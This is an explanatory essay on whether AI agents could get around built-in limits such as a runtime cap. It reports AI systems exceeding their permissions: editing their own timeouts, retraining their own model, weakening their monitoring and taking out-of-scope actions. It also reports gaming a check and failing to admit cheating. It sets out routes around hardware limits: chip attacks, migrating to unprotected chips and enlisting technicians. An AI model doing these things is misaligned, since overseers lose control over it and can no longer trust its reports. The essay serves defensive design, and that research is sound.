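Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built robots from motorised bars that stretch from 28 to 43 cm and have magnets at both ends. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. On a specially built track, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined into a larger flat shape. That shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick. It then went down a slope 66.5% faster, because each step took 16 seconds instead of 36, though it covered less ground. In another experiment, a robot dropped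 a bar that had run out of power and picked up a replacement.

The journal *Science Advances* published the work in July 2025, and Columbia Engineering presented it as a step towards self-sustaining groups of robots. But a person at a keyboard controlled all of the robots, so they did not decide to grow, and the researchers kept adjusting the track over 37 attempts at the tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations with random commands, in which the flat shape formed 44.3% of the time and the tetrahedron never formed.

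The bars, which cost more than $200 each in materials, arrived finished and with charged batteries. *Self-Concern Across Scales* distinguishes between machines that assemble copies from supplied materials and machines that make their own parts, as living things do, and notes that robots could not yet make their own parts. The difference matters because a robot that grows by adding finished bars also acquires the limit built into each one, which is that the bar contracts and lets go of its neighbours when its battery runs low.

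### The chip supply chain

Making a processor is much harder than joining bars, and no AI can yet do it without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of METR guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, including miners, power workers and chip factory staff. Lee adds that much of what chip workers know isn't written down. If they all disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take everyone else decades to restart production.

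Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn much of it by trial and error. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree largely about robots. Cotra thinks the main thing robots lack is intelligence, while Lee doubts that their hands, durability and repair costs will improve quickly enough.

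A Samsung engineer who develops AI for a chip factory is also sceptical, at least about the next few years. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the engineer imagines AI that can do all desk work at ten times human speed, with humanoid robots available immediately. Even then, the engineer estimates, chip output would grow by only 8.4% to 9.1% a year, up from 7%. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will speed up after software does, at first through people working under AI direction. To get a chip without a timer, an AI would therefore still need people to make it. AI Impacts points out that an AI would put itself at risk if it got rid of people before it could run its own supply chain.

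### Moving to machines that already exist

Moving is a nearer concern because the hardware already exists. How near depends mostly on the model's size. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Hintze expects that a current large model would be easy to detect if it spread secretly, though better hardware and algorithms could change this.

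Small models can run on more devices than large ones. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices. Nolan reports that the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, where it ran slowly. With the same number of parameters per box, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need about 2,900 boxes.

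In a simulated network, the larger open model GLM-5.2 copied itself to every machine in four of five trials, while smaller models completed only some of the steps. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the models to spread and had left the machines without passwords. The trials suggest that a model can have the skill to copy itself across a network, but they provide little evidence about whether it would have the motive or get the access outside a test.

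Slower hardware also makes moving less attractive to an agent that wants more working time. If the new machines run the research agent at less than a third of its old speed, it will do less in 24 hours than it used to do in eight.

### A million ways in principle

Omohundro told his audience that there are "a million ways to get around constraints". That may be true across all imaginable systems and situations, but any particular agent can use only the ways that its tools, permissions and skills allow. Many of these, including retraining, starting a successor and moving, also require processor time that the agent may not have. A company that controls every processor the agent can use could block all three without having to anticipate each variation. It would have to check again whenever it gave the agent new tools or a more capable model.

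Omohundro later placed more trust in barriers. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose chips that run a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. Even an untrusted AI could write the proof, because simple and reliable hardware can check it. They argue that an AI "can't do what's provably impossible", however intelligent it becomes.

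*On Controllability of AI* (2020) expresses doubt that anyone could prove such things about a very complex system. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics that may be wrong. Complexity is a stronger objection to a proof that an AI will behave well than to a proof that a timer works, since a timer only has to count to eight hours and halt a processor. But a proof covers only what is in its specification. If the specification covers only one chip, the agent could continue its work on another.

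## What have AI systems done so far to their own limits and models?

By late 2026, AI systems had edited their own time limits, code and weights. In many of these cases researchers had told them to, so the cases show that a system can make such changes but not whether it would do so unprompted. Other systems made changes that nobody had asked for. The hardest question in those cases is whether the system objected to the limit or changed it only because it blocked a task.

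### An agent that retrained its own model

Irregular, an AI security company, published the main experiment on this in September 2026, in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. The company built a system around an open-weights model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and change. One instance of the model worked as a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded the same set of weights, so replacing those weights would change the application and every later instance of the agent.

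The application translated plain requests, such as adding a column to a table, into a query language called kelp. The language was fictional, so the model could not have learned it in training, and the application initially scored 0% on a set of test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular did not mention training, weights or deployment in the instruction. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing it, the model's weights, training software and the means to deploy a new model.

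The agent traced the wrong outputs to the shared model, fine-tuned it and replaced the old version with the new one. The change affected future instances of the agent, so the agent was closer to setting up a successor than to editing itself while running.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when Irregular gave them a clear way to fix the problem in the application itself. Capability also mattered, as capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or files suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

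Some agents replaced their own model unprompted, but Irregular had deliberately given them access to everything they needed, to see whether this would happen. A company that keeps its model weights out of its coding agents' reach would not see the same behaviour. Irregular argues that setups like the one it tested are becoming more common, as organisations host capable models themselves and use one model for several purposes.

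The agent showed little sign of objecting to anything. The model's ignorance of kelp was a gap in its knowledge that nobody had put there to restrict it. The agent also seems to have treated retraining as one repair among several, since retraining was less likely when a simpler repair was available.

Irregular also showed that this kind of self-modification could remove a built-in limit, in this case a refusal that the model had learned in training. Every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model then lost the refusal. In another result, an updated model absorbed sensitive information and could reproduce it later without access to the original source.

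Neither result depends on the agent wanting to remove a restriction. Irregular points out that the full effects of training are hard to determine. An agent that checked only whether the application now worked would resemble the ignorant agent in Everitt and colleagues' theory, which overlooks how its edits change itself. If the research agent's trained tiredness were in a shared model like this one, a repair to something else could remove it without anyone having decided to do so. The company might have approved the agent training models and deploying software, but never approved it retraining and deploying the model it runs on.

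### The AI Scientist and its time limit

A much simpler limit had already failed in 2024. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, generates research ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, according to *The AI Scientist* (2024). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of the system changing the limit from two hours to four.

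The time limit was a very weak runtime limit because the AI Scientist had permission to rewrite the code that set it. It applied to each experiment, not to the AI Scientist's own running time.

Nobody had asked for the edit or was testing for it. Dharna and colleagues collect behaviour that surprised researchers who were studying something else, and they mostly exclude staged tests. The case is therefore better evidence than Irregular's of what can happen without encouragement. It is poor evidence of how often this happens, because the collection leaves out runs in which nothing surprising occurred.

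The AI Scientist extended the time limit when an experiment had overrun, apparently to let the experiment finish. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person intervened. This looks more like a programming mistake than an attempt to copy itself. The researchers blamed such incidents on weak containment and recommended stricter limits on internet access and storage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a newer version that restricts each run's experiments to files in their own working folder.

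### Tests in which the agent has to lift a limit

A few months after the AI Scientist appeared, *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) introduced tests that an agent can pass only by changing itself. In one, the agent has to solve a long series of arithmetic problems but can send only a limited number of messages, a cap set in a settings file that it can edit. In another, the agent responds too slowly to finish in time unless it changes a setting. The easier versions give more hints. In the hardest version, the agent has to read a nearby file before making its edit, because it shuts down if the edit breaks the rules explained there.

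No model passed the hardest versions, even in the best of ten attempts. The leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, could usually do the arithmetic when no limit interfered. They succeeded about half the time when the instructions explained which setting to change. Fronsdal and Lindner concluded that the models mostly failed to work out for themselves that they should change their settings. The failures with full instructions suggest that the models also lacked some of the skill to do so.

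The researchers also had a weaker model monitor the agent's written reasoning for plans to modify itself. The monitor missed 1.7% of these plans and raised false alarms 3% of the time. But it had nothing to read when the agent acted without writing out its reasoning, and the agent still kept 40% to 60% of its usual performance.

These tests give little evidence of what an agent would do unprompted, because Fronsdal and Lindner chose instructions that brought out the most self-reasoning and the task required the agent to lift the cap. The scores are also two years old and probably understate what models can do now. Retraining and replacing a model, as Irregular's agent did without a hint, is a much bigger task than changing a number in a settings file.

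### A system built to rewrite its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to modify itself. The original Gödel machine needs a proof before each change. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine runs a test instead. It picks a coding agent from an archive, and the agent proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system then tries the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if the new version can still edit code.

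Over 80 rounds, the system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The models' weights stayed frozen, and the gains came from changes to the harness, such as better tools for editing files and better handling of long inputs.

The system also gamed a check when researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used their tools. One version got a perfect score by interfering with the records the check relied on, without solving the problem.

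The agent was assigned to modify itself, so the rise in scores shows only that it could, not that it would do so unprompted. It did game the check unprompted, but that is a doubtful example of escaping a limit. The check measured the agent's performance and did not restrict what it could do, so defeating it was more like wireheading (tampering with its own reward signal).

Later self-improving systems differ in how much they let the agent change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself, though its tasks and evaluation stay fixed. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own harness but not the code that grades it. The system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte, and it holds a self-modification for review if the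 gain is suspiciously large. Once an agent reaches its spending cap, the system ends the run at the next call to the model.

### Models that edit their own weights

When an agent fine-tunes a model, a training program calculates the new weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could work out the changes itself. They gave models from the Qwen3.5 family access to their own weights, their graded answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs. They blocked ordinary training and told the models to reduce a common failure without losing accuracy.

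In its best of eight sessions, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of the sessions. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew its edits after they ruined its answers, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

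The best edit also reduced the number of answers that hit the length cap. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the cap. The AI Scientist had responded to a similar overrun by extending the limit, whereas this model learned to waste less of the length it was allowed. Fan and colleagues had fixed the cap, so their experiment can't show whether the model would have raised it instead if it could.

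In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent with 27 billion parameters found that one of its habits wasted about a third of its steps. It traced the habit to one direction inside its network, roughly a single pattern of activity, and weakened it by changing one layer. It kept this edit and rejected the others it tried.

If trained tiredness also depended on a single pattern of activity, a small edit might weaken it without retraining the whole model. But a drive that designers added on purpose may be more complex than a wasteful habit. The agent also had a clear measure of success, because it could count the wasted steps.

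A large model can also edit a smaller one. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, discusses an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. One critic, Sean Goedecke, replied that Astra had taken the same steps as a human researcher would. That counts against calling the edit superhuman, but a designer who wants a limit to last needs it to withstand ordinary methods too.

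In all these experiments, researchers set the task and supplied the access to weights that a deployed AI normally lacks.

### Letting models decide when to stop

Stroganov (2026) gave models more choice about what to change in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*. Six models received tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They could test each draft in conversations, adopt it, or declare that they had finished. In 18 of the 54 runs, Stroganov assigned no goal and told the models what they did with the tools was up to them.

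How long a model kept revising its instructions depended mostly on which model it was. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always decided they had finished, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. When Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to more than 100 revisions, the model was still adding to its instructions.

All six models wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts, and these values survived repeated revision. This slightly supports goal preservation, but Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models then behaved. The prompts also started empty, so they contained no limit for a model to remove. A capped session or a trained refusal would have better tested whether a model left to itself objects to being restricted.

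### Unwanted actions during ordinary work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks because it took unwanted actions, then restored limited access after adding safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two incidents in October in which agents weakened safety monitoring after interpreting routine instructions as permission. Popular AI's *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026) describes a September disclosure that some models in training had left unauthorised instructions for later stages of their own work.

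Most of this evidence concerns outside controls, not built-in limits. But the incidents do show agents weakening a safeguard without being asked to, while they were doing ordinary work.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes tried to cheat by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit it.

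### In the way of a task, or unwanted in itself?

The AI Scientist objected to its two-hour limit while an experiment was overrunning, in the sense that it would have done better without the limit. That kind of objection ends when the task does. An agent with a lasting objection would try to remove a limit even when its current task didn't require doing so.

| System | Could it make the change? | Did it do so unprompted? | Did it have a lasting objection? |
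|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that retrained its model | Yes, but not reliably | Yes, with the tools in reach | No sign of one |
| AI Scientist | Yes, in code it could edit | Yes | No sign of one, since it acted on overruns |
| Agents in the MISR tests | In some easier versions | No, the task required it | The tests can't show this |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, in its harness | Only the gaming of the check | No sign of one |
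| Model that edited its own weights | Yes, at 27 billion parameters | No | It had no restriction to remove |
| OpenAI's agents | Yes, they weakened monitoring | Yes, though they took instructions as permission | Unclear |
| Models in AISI's cybersecurity tests | Unclear, since the percentages count attempts | Apparently | The percentages can't show this |

The best evidence about motive comes from cases where the agent had another way to finish its task. In Irregular's experiment, agents were less likely to propose fine-tuning when there was a clear fix in the application. If they had wanted to change their model for its own sake, having an easier fix should have made no difference.

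In some of AISI's test runs, however, agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so necessity doesn't explain everything they did. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute found 19 out-of-scope actions in only 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they ran. The institute had also turned off safety filters and given some agents faulty prompts, and exceeding instructions doesn't necessarily mean that an agent objects to a limit.

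A more direct test, which none of these experiments included, would give an agent the means to remove a limit that doesn't affect its task. For example, researchers could give the research agent a two-hour job and permission to edit its eight-hour cap. If the agent still raised the cap, it couldn't be because the job required more time.

None of the agents altered a hardware limit either. The lost refusal is the closest any of them came to removing an internal drive, but an agent can train away a refusal it doesn't object to.

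An agent's reason for removing a limit affects which remedy will work. If agents mostly remove limits that block a task, giving them an easy, permitted alternative, such as a way to ask for more time, should make removal less common, as the simpler fix did for Irregular. Such an alternative would do little to stop an agent that set out to remove the limit regardless of its task.

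## How well do limits built into hardware hold?

The AI Scientist could extend its time limit because the limit was a number in code it had permission to edit. Engineers can instead put the number in the chip and use cryptography to control who can change it. Phones and servers already contain most of the parts this requires. No AI system in the cases so far attacked such a limit, so most of the evidence on how well these limits hold comes from people who attacked chips they owned or could touch.

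### How a chip enforces a limit

The protection relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked numbers: a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Only someone with the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

During manufacture, the maker burns a root key into the chip by altering tiny fuses. The chip typically holds the maker's public key, which it uses to check the maker's signatures, and a secret key of its own. Software can't replace either key, because nothing can reset the fuses.

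The next step protects the firmware, the low-level code that operates the chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a device with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Many devices also block older versions, so an attacker can't reinstall one with a known flaw.

Many processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that keeps its data encrypted and separate from the rest of the machine. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that these areas are meant to stay secure even when attackers control all of the system's software.

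Attestation lets someone check remotely what software the machine is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. Because this only produces a report, a developer can still run different software on the same machine, as Petrie and Aarne point out, although that software won't get the approved signature.

The operators can turn the report into a limit by requiring a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that gives each chip a finite budget of computation. The chip's firmware or hardware counts what it uses and, when the budget runs out, shuts the chip down or slows it severely until somebody renews the licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026) adds an expiry date and a maximum, fixed in the silicon, that no licence can exceed. The chip checks all this without a network connection.

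### The eight-hour timer

For the research agent, the licence could be a short signed message naming the chip, a limit of 8 hours and the date, 10 March. The protected part of the chip would check the signature, count the working time and halt the processor after 8 hours. If the agent changed the 8 to 24, the signature would no longer match. Even if an operator signed a licence for 24 hours, the chip would still stop after 8, because that maximum would be fixed in the silicon.

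Small design mistakes could still let the agent get around the limit. The count has to survive a restart, or the agent could get a fresh eight hours by restarting the machine. The agent must not be able to set the clock, or it could move the date forward to tomorrow. The chip also has to reject a licence it has already used, for example by sending a new random number, called a nonce, with each request and accepting only a licence that contains that number.

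A chip that needs a licence stays off until somebody allows it to run, whereas a chip with a plain timer runs until something stops it. With a licence, an agent therefore gains nothing by cutting the connection to its operators. But a lost signing key or a slow reply also stops legitimate work. An agent that obtained the signing key could write its own licences, up to the maximum set in the silicon.

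### The main proposals

Most of this research grew out of governments' worries about chip smuggling and rival states, and few of the proposals were written with a disobedient AI in mind. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, asked whether policies on AI chips could be built into the chips themselves. Also in 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND examined two designs, the renewable licence and the fixed set, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. A fixed set would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips, so that buyers couldn't combine thousands of them into a supercomputer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, also covers secure location reports and trustworthy measurements of a chip's work, including its hours of operation.

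*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, the flexHEG, meant to let rival states check each other's AI development without seeing each other's secrets. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, simpler processor called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, which can measure what the chip is doing and cut it off. To limit the research agent, the guarantee processor could count the hours and stop passing instructions after the eighth.

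If sensors detect someone trying to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless its owner installs a signed update about every three months.

A flexHEG would use up some of the chip's capacity, because it has to encrypt the data that leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip that can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Its fast link to neighbouring chips carries 900 billion bytes per second, and encrypting each byte takes about 75 operations:

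900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

Encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's main memory about 11%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally tolerate an extra cost of 1–2%, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the scheme.

The delay may matter more than the cost. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the device to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total delay 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer had started in December 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for advanced AI between 2030 and 2034. Adding a device to existing servers, for example by replacing the network card, would be quicker, but an attacker could detach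 it more easily.

Several engineering problems remain. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let heat out without letting tools in. An enclosure that holds many chips is also hard to maintain because, for security, nobody should open it to replace a broken one. Petrie and Aarne think that national governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

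*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks throughout the chip, so that an attacker who disables one still has to deal with the others. Each request for permission to run would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip. That could worry operators of data centres with no outside connection, because secrets could leak out with the request.

Hardware off-switches, on-chip counting of computation and hardware-enforced licences still need research and development before they can be installed, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility.

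### What companies and lawmakers had done by late 2026

Companies have made more progress on guarding agents from outside. In September 2026 NVIDIA announced Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate processor from the agent. Lacsina (2026) reports in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its software boundary. NVIDIA describes Sentry as outside both the agent and the host software, so it is not a built-in limit, even though it uses its own hardware.

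AMD is building protection against physical attack into the back of its chips' silicon, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026).

American lawmakers have focused on where chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that shows whether they have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would accept periodic inspections instead of a mechanism built into the chip, and would give officials up to a year to impose the requirement.

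The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In December 2026 lawmakers put language from the act into the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

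Making a chip report its location doesn't stop it from running. Another bill, introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Such an order helps only after someone has noticed a problem and identified the machines involved. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, warn that stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may take several broad and disruptive shutdowns at once.

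### When the owner is the attacker

Many people wanted to remove a limit that NVIDIA built into a new graphics card, the RTX 3060, in February 2021. The card halved its speed when it detected that it was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA was trying to make the card less attractive to miners, who were buying cards intended for gamers. According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 mining limiter has an embarrassingly easy workaround* (2021), a company spokesman said that "a secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

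A month later NVIDIA accidentally released a driver without the complete limiter, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. A signature check doesn't protect against this kind of mistake, because the driver did come from NVIDIA.

NVIDIA then introduced an improved limiter and used it on most of its range. In August 2021 the mining-software company NiceHash found a way to restore 70% of the limited cards' normal mining performance, and in 2022 it restored full performance on all but two limited models, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports. The limiter's task was harder than a timer's, because it had to recognise one kind of calculation and slow only that, whereas a timer can stop everything.

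Cheap equipment has also defeated much more sophisticated protection. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built, for less than 50 euros, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The board manipulated the signals between them to reach protected memory that Intel and AMD processors are supposed to keep closed. The attack, called Battering RAM, leaves no trace. The researchers say the makers can't easily fix the weakness because it is in the hardware design.

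Later that year, a team from Georgia Tech and two partners demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment placed similarly between processor and memory to extract secret keys, including those used for attestation. According to CyberInsider, the equipment cost less than $1,000. An owner with a stolen attestation key could falsely certify that a machine is running particular software. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection.

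Neither attack would necessarily defeat the eight-hour timer. Both target the connection between the processor and its memory, so they shouldn't affect a count that never leaves the chip. But if the operators relied on attestation to confirm that the timer was working, they could receive a valid signature on a false report.

### A program without hands

Each of the 2025 attacks required someone to fit a device inside a server. A research agent that acts only through software can't do that, however little the device costs. Even if it took over the whole operating system, it would still face the protection these chips were designed to provide.

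It is also harder for an agent to attack a chip than for an owner, who can keep the chip in a private workshop for years. If the agent is the attacker, the owner can lock the room, monitor the machine and replace a chip that behaves oddly. The agent's timer therefore doesn't need to withstand attacks by a government, as a flexHEG should. Much of this protection is lost if the owner also wants the agent to work a ninth hour, as a company might if its expensive processors would otherwise sit idle.

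Software alone can still defeat some hardware limits. NiceHash restored full mining speed with a program, so an agent with the same skills could have done it too. Software can even disturb a chip physically. In the Plundervolt attack, which researchers demonstrated in 2019, a program with high-level permissions lowered a processor's voltage until calculations inside Intel's protected area went wrong. Intel responded by letting computers lock the voltage control. Designers of a chip timer would similarly have to prevent the agent from tampering with the timer's power supply, clock and firmware updates.

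An agent that can enlist people is more dangerous, because people can do the physical work for it. KU Leuven mentions data centre maintenance staff as possible attackers, and a technician might install a part without knowing what it was for. A robot that repairs servers could do the same work if the agent controlled it. The safety of the timer would then depend partly on locks, cameras and seals, and on who checks the work.

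Random inspections are much more likely to detect tampering if many chips have been altered than if only one has. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips and inspectors examine 100 at random. If a technician has altered one chip, the inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it. If the technician has altered 20, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). A large model that needs many altered chips at once would therefore be easier to detect than a small one that can run on a single altered chip.

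### The agent may run on another chip

The main weakness of a hardware limit is that it doesn't carry over if the agent moves to another machine, even if the chip is hard to tamper with.

Putting a timer in every new chip would help only gradually, because older chips without timers would keep working. Petrie and colleagues expect that determined actors will always find some computing power without flexHEGs, so flexHEGs could govern only the AI projects that need the most computation. The unprotected supply could be large. Tavenner equates the 450,000 smuggled chips to one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers.

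Designers could try to have all chips recognise the agent and add up its hours. The simplest way to recognise it would be to compare a fingerprint of its weights with a list. But changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the chips would treat a slightly fine-tuned copy as a different agent.

Encrypting the weights is more promising, because the chips don't have to recognise anything. The operators would keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to machines that could prove they had a working timer. A copied file would be useless on any other machine. Petrie and colleagues list this idea, which they call controlled deployment, among the uses of flexHEGs. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new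 open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

The approved chips' licences would have to draw on one shared total of eight hours, so that the agent couldn't get more time by switching chips. The lock also has to work every time, because anyone who obtains an unencrypted copy of the weights can keep it. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could pass off an unapproved machine as an approved one and request the weights for it.

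### A mind that can't leave its hardware

Encryption ties a model to certain chips, though the model would run equally well on others. An alternative is to build an AI that works only on one piece of hardware. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this "mortal computation" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022).

Digital computers follow their instructions exactly, so the same weights produce nearly the same behaviour on any suitable machine. That precision takes energy and makes chips expensive to manufacture. Hinton suggested cheaper analogue hardware, in which each weight is a physical property such as how well a tiny component conducts electricity. Applying a voltage to the component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. Currents that meet on a wire add up, so the circuit itself performs the arithmetic. No two devices would be quite the same. Each would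 learn to use its own quirks, so its weights would be of little use in another device, and what it had learned would be lost when the hardware failed.

Hinton proposed this to save energy, not to restrict an AI. He also needed a different way to train the network, because the standard method, backpropagation, requires an accurate model of the hardware's calculation to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. Hinton's method doesn't need such a model. Instead, each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. It performed nearly as well as backpropagation on small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. But Hinton ran these tests on ordinary digital computers, so they don't show that a capable mortal AI is possible.

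In a much smaller experiment, a circuit came to depend on its chip by accident. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a chip whose connections software can rearrange, and limited the circuit to 100 of the chip's cells, with no clock. A program tested 50 random designs on the real chip, combined the best ones, made small random changes and repeated. After several thousand rounds, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

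A few of the cells had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They were probably affecting their neighbours through physical effects that a circuit diagram doesn't show. The design also worked less well when Thompson loaded it onto another part of the same chip.

If the research agent depended on its chip in this way, copying its weights to a machine without a timer would no longer free it from the cap. It could still leave an ordinary program running elsewhere, or teach a new machine by example. Hinton describes how the new machine could learn to match both the old machine's answers and the probabilities the old machine assigns to wrong answers, which carry extra information. Hintze's experiments suggest that this kind of teaching is slow and loses a good deal of knowledge.

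After Thompson moved the circuit, further evolution restored its performance in far fewer rounds than the original design had needed. In later work with Paul Layzell, he evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures, and the resulting circuits worked in all of those conditions. An agent with access to a second machine might likewise save time by starting from its old weights and retraining until it could run on either machine. Designers who relied on an agent's dependence on one machine would have to measure how much retraining a copy needs to run on another.

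They would also give up much of what makes digital AI convenient:

- **Copying.** A company can train a digital model once and run thousands of copies. If training cost $100 million, each additional mortal model might cost nearly as much again, unless learning from the first one proved much cheaper.
- **Backup.** Operators could save the weights and restore them after a bad change, but only while the original hardware still worked.
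- **Inspection.** Researchers often test many identical copies of a model and study its weights directly. They would have only one copy of a mortal model, and would need to understand its hardware to make sense of its weights. Even Thompson's circuit of 100 cells was hard to explain.

A mortal AI would probably also be less powerful. Hinton later argued that digital systems have a large advantage over brains because many copies can learn different things and then share their weights, whereas people have to pass on what they know through language. A mortal AI wouldn't have this advantage, which someone who wants to limit an AI might welcome. But it would also have more to lose from a permanent shutdown.

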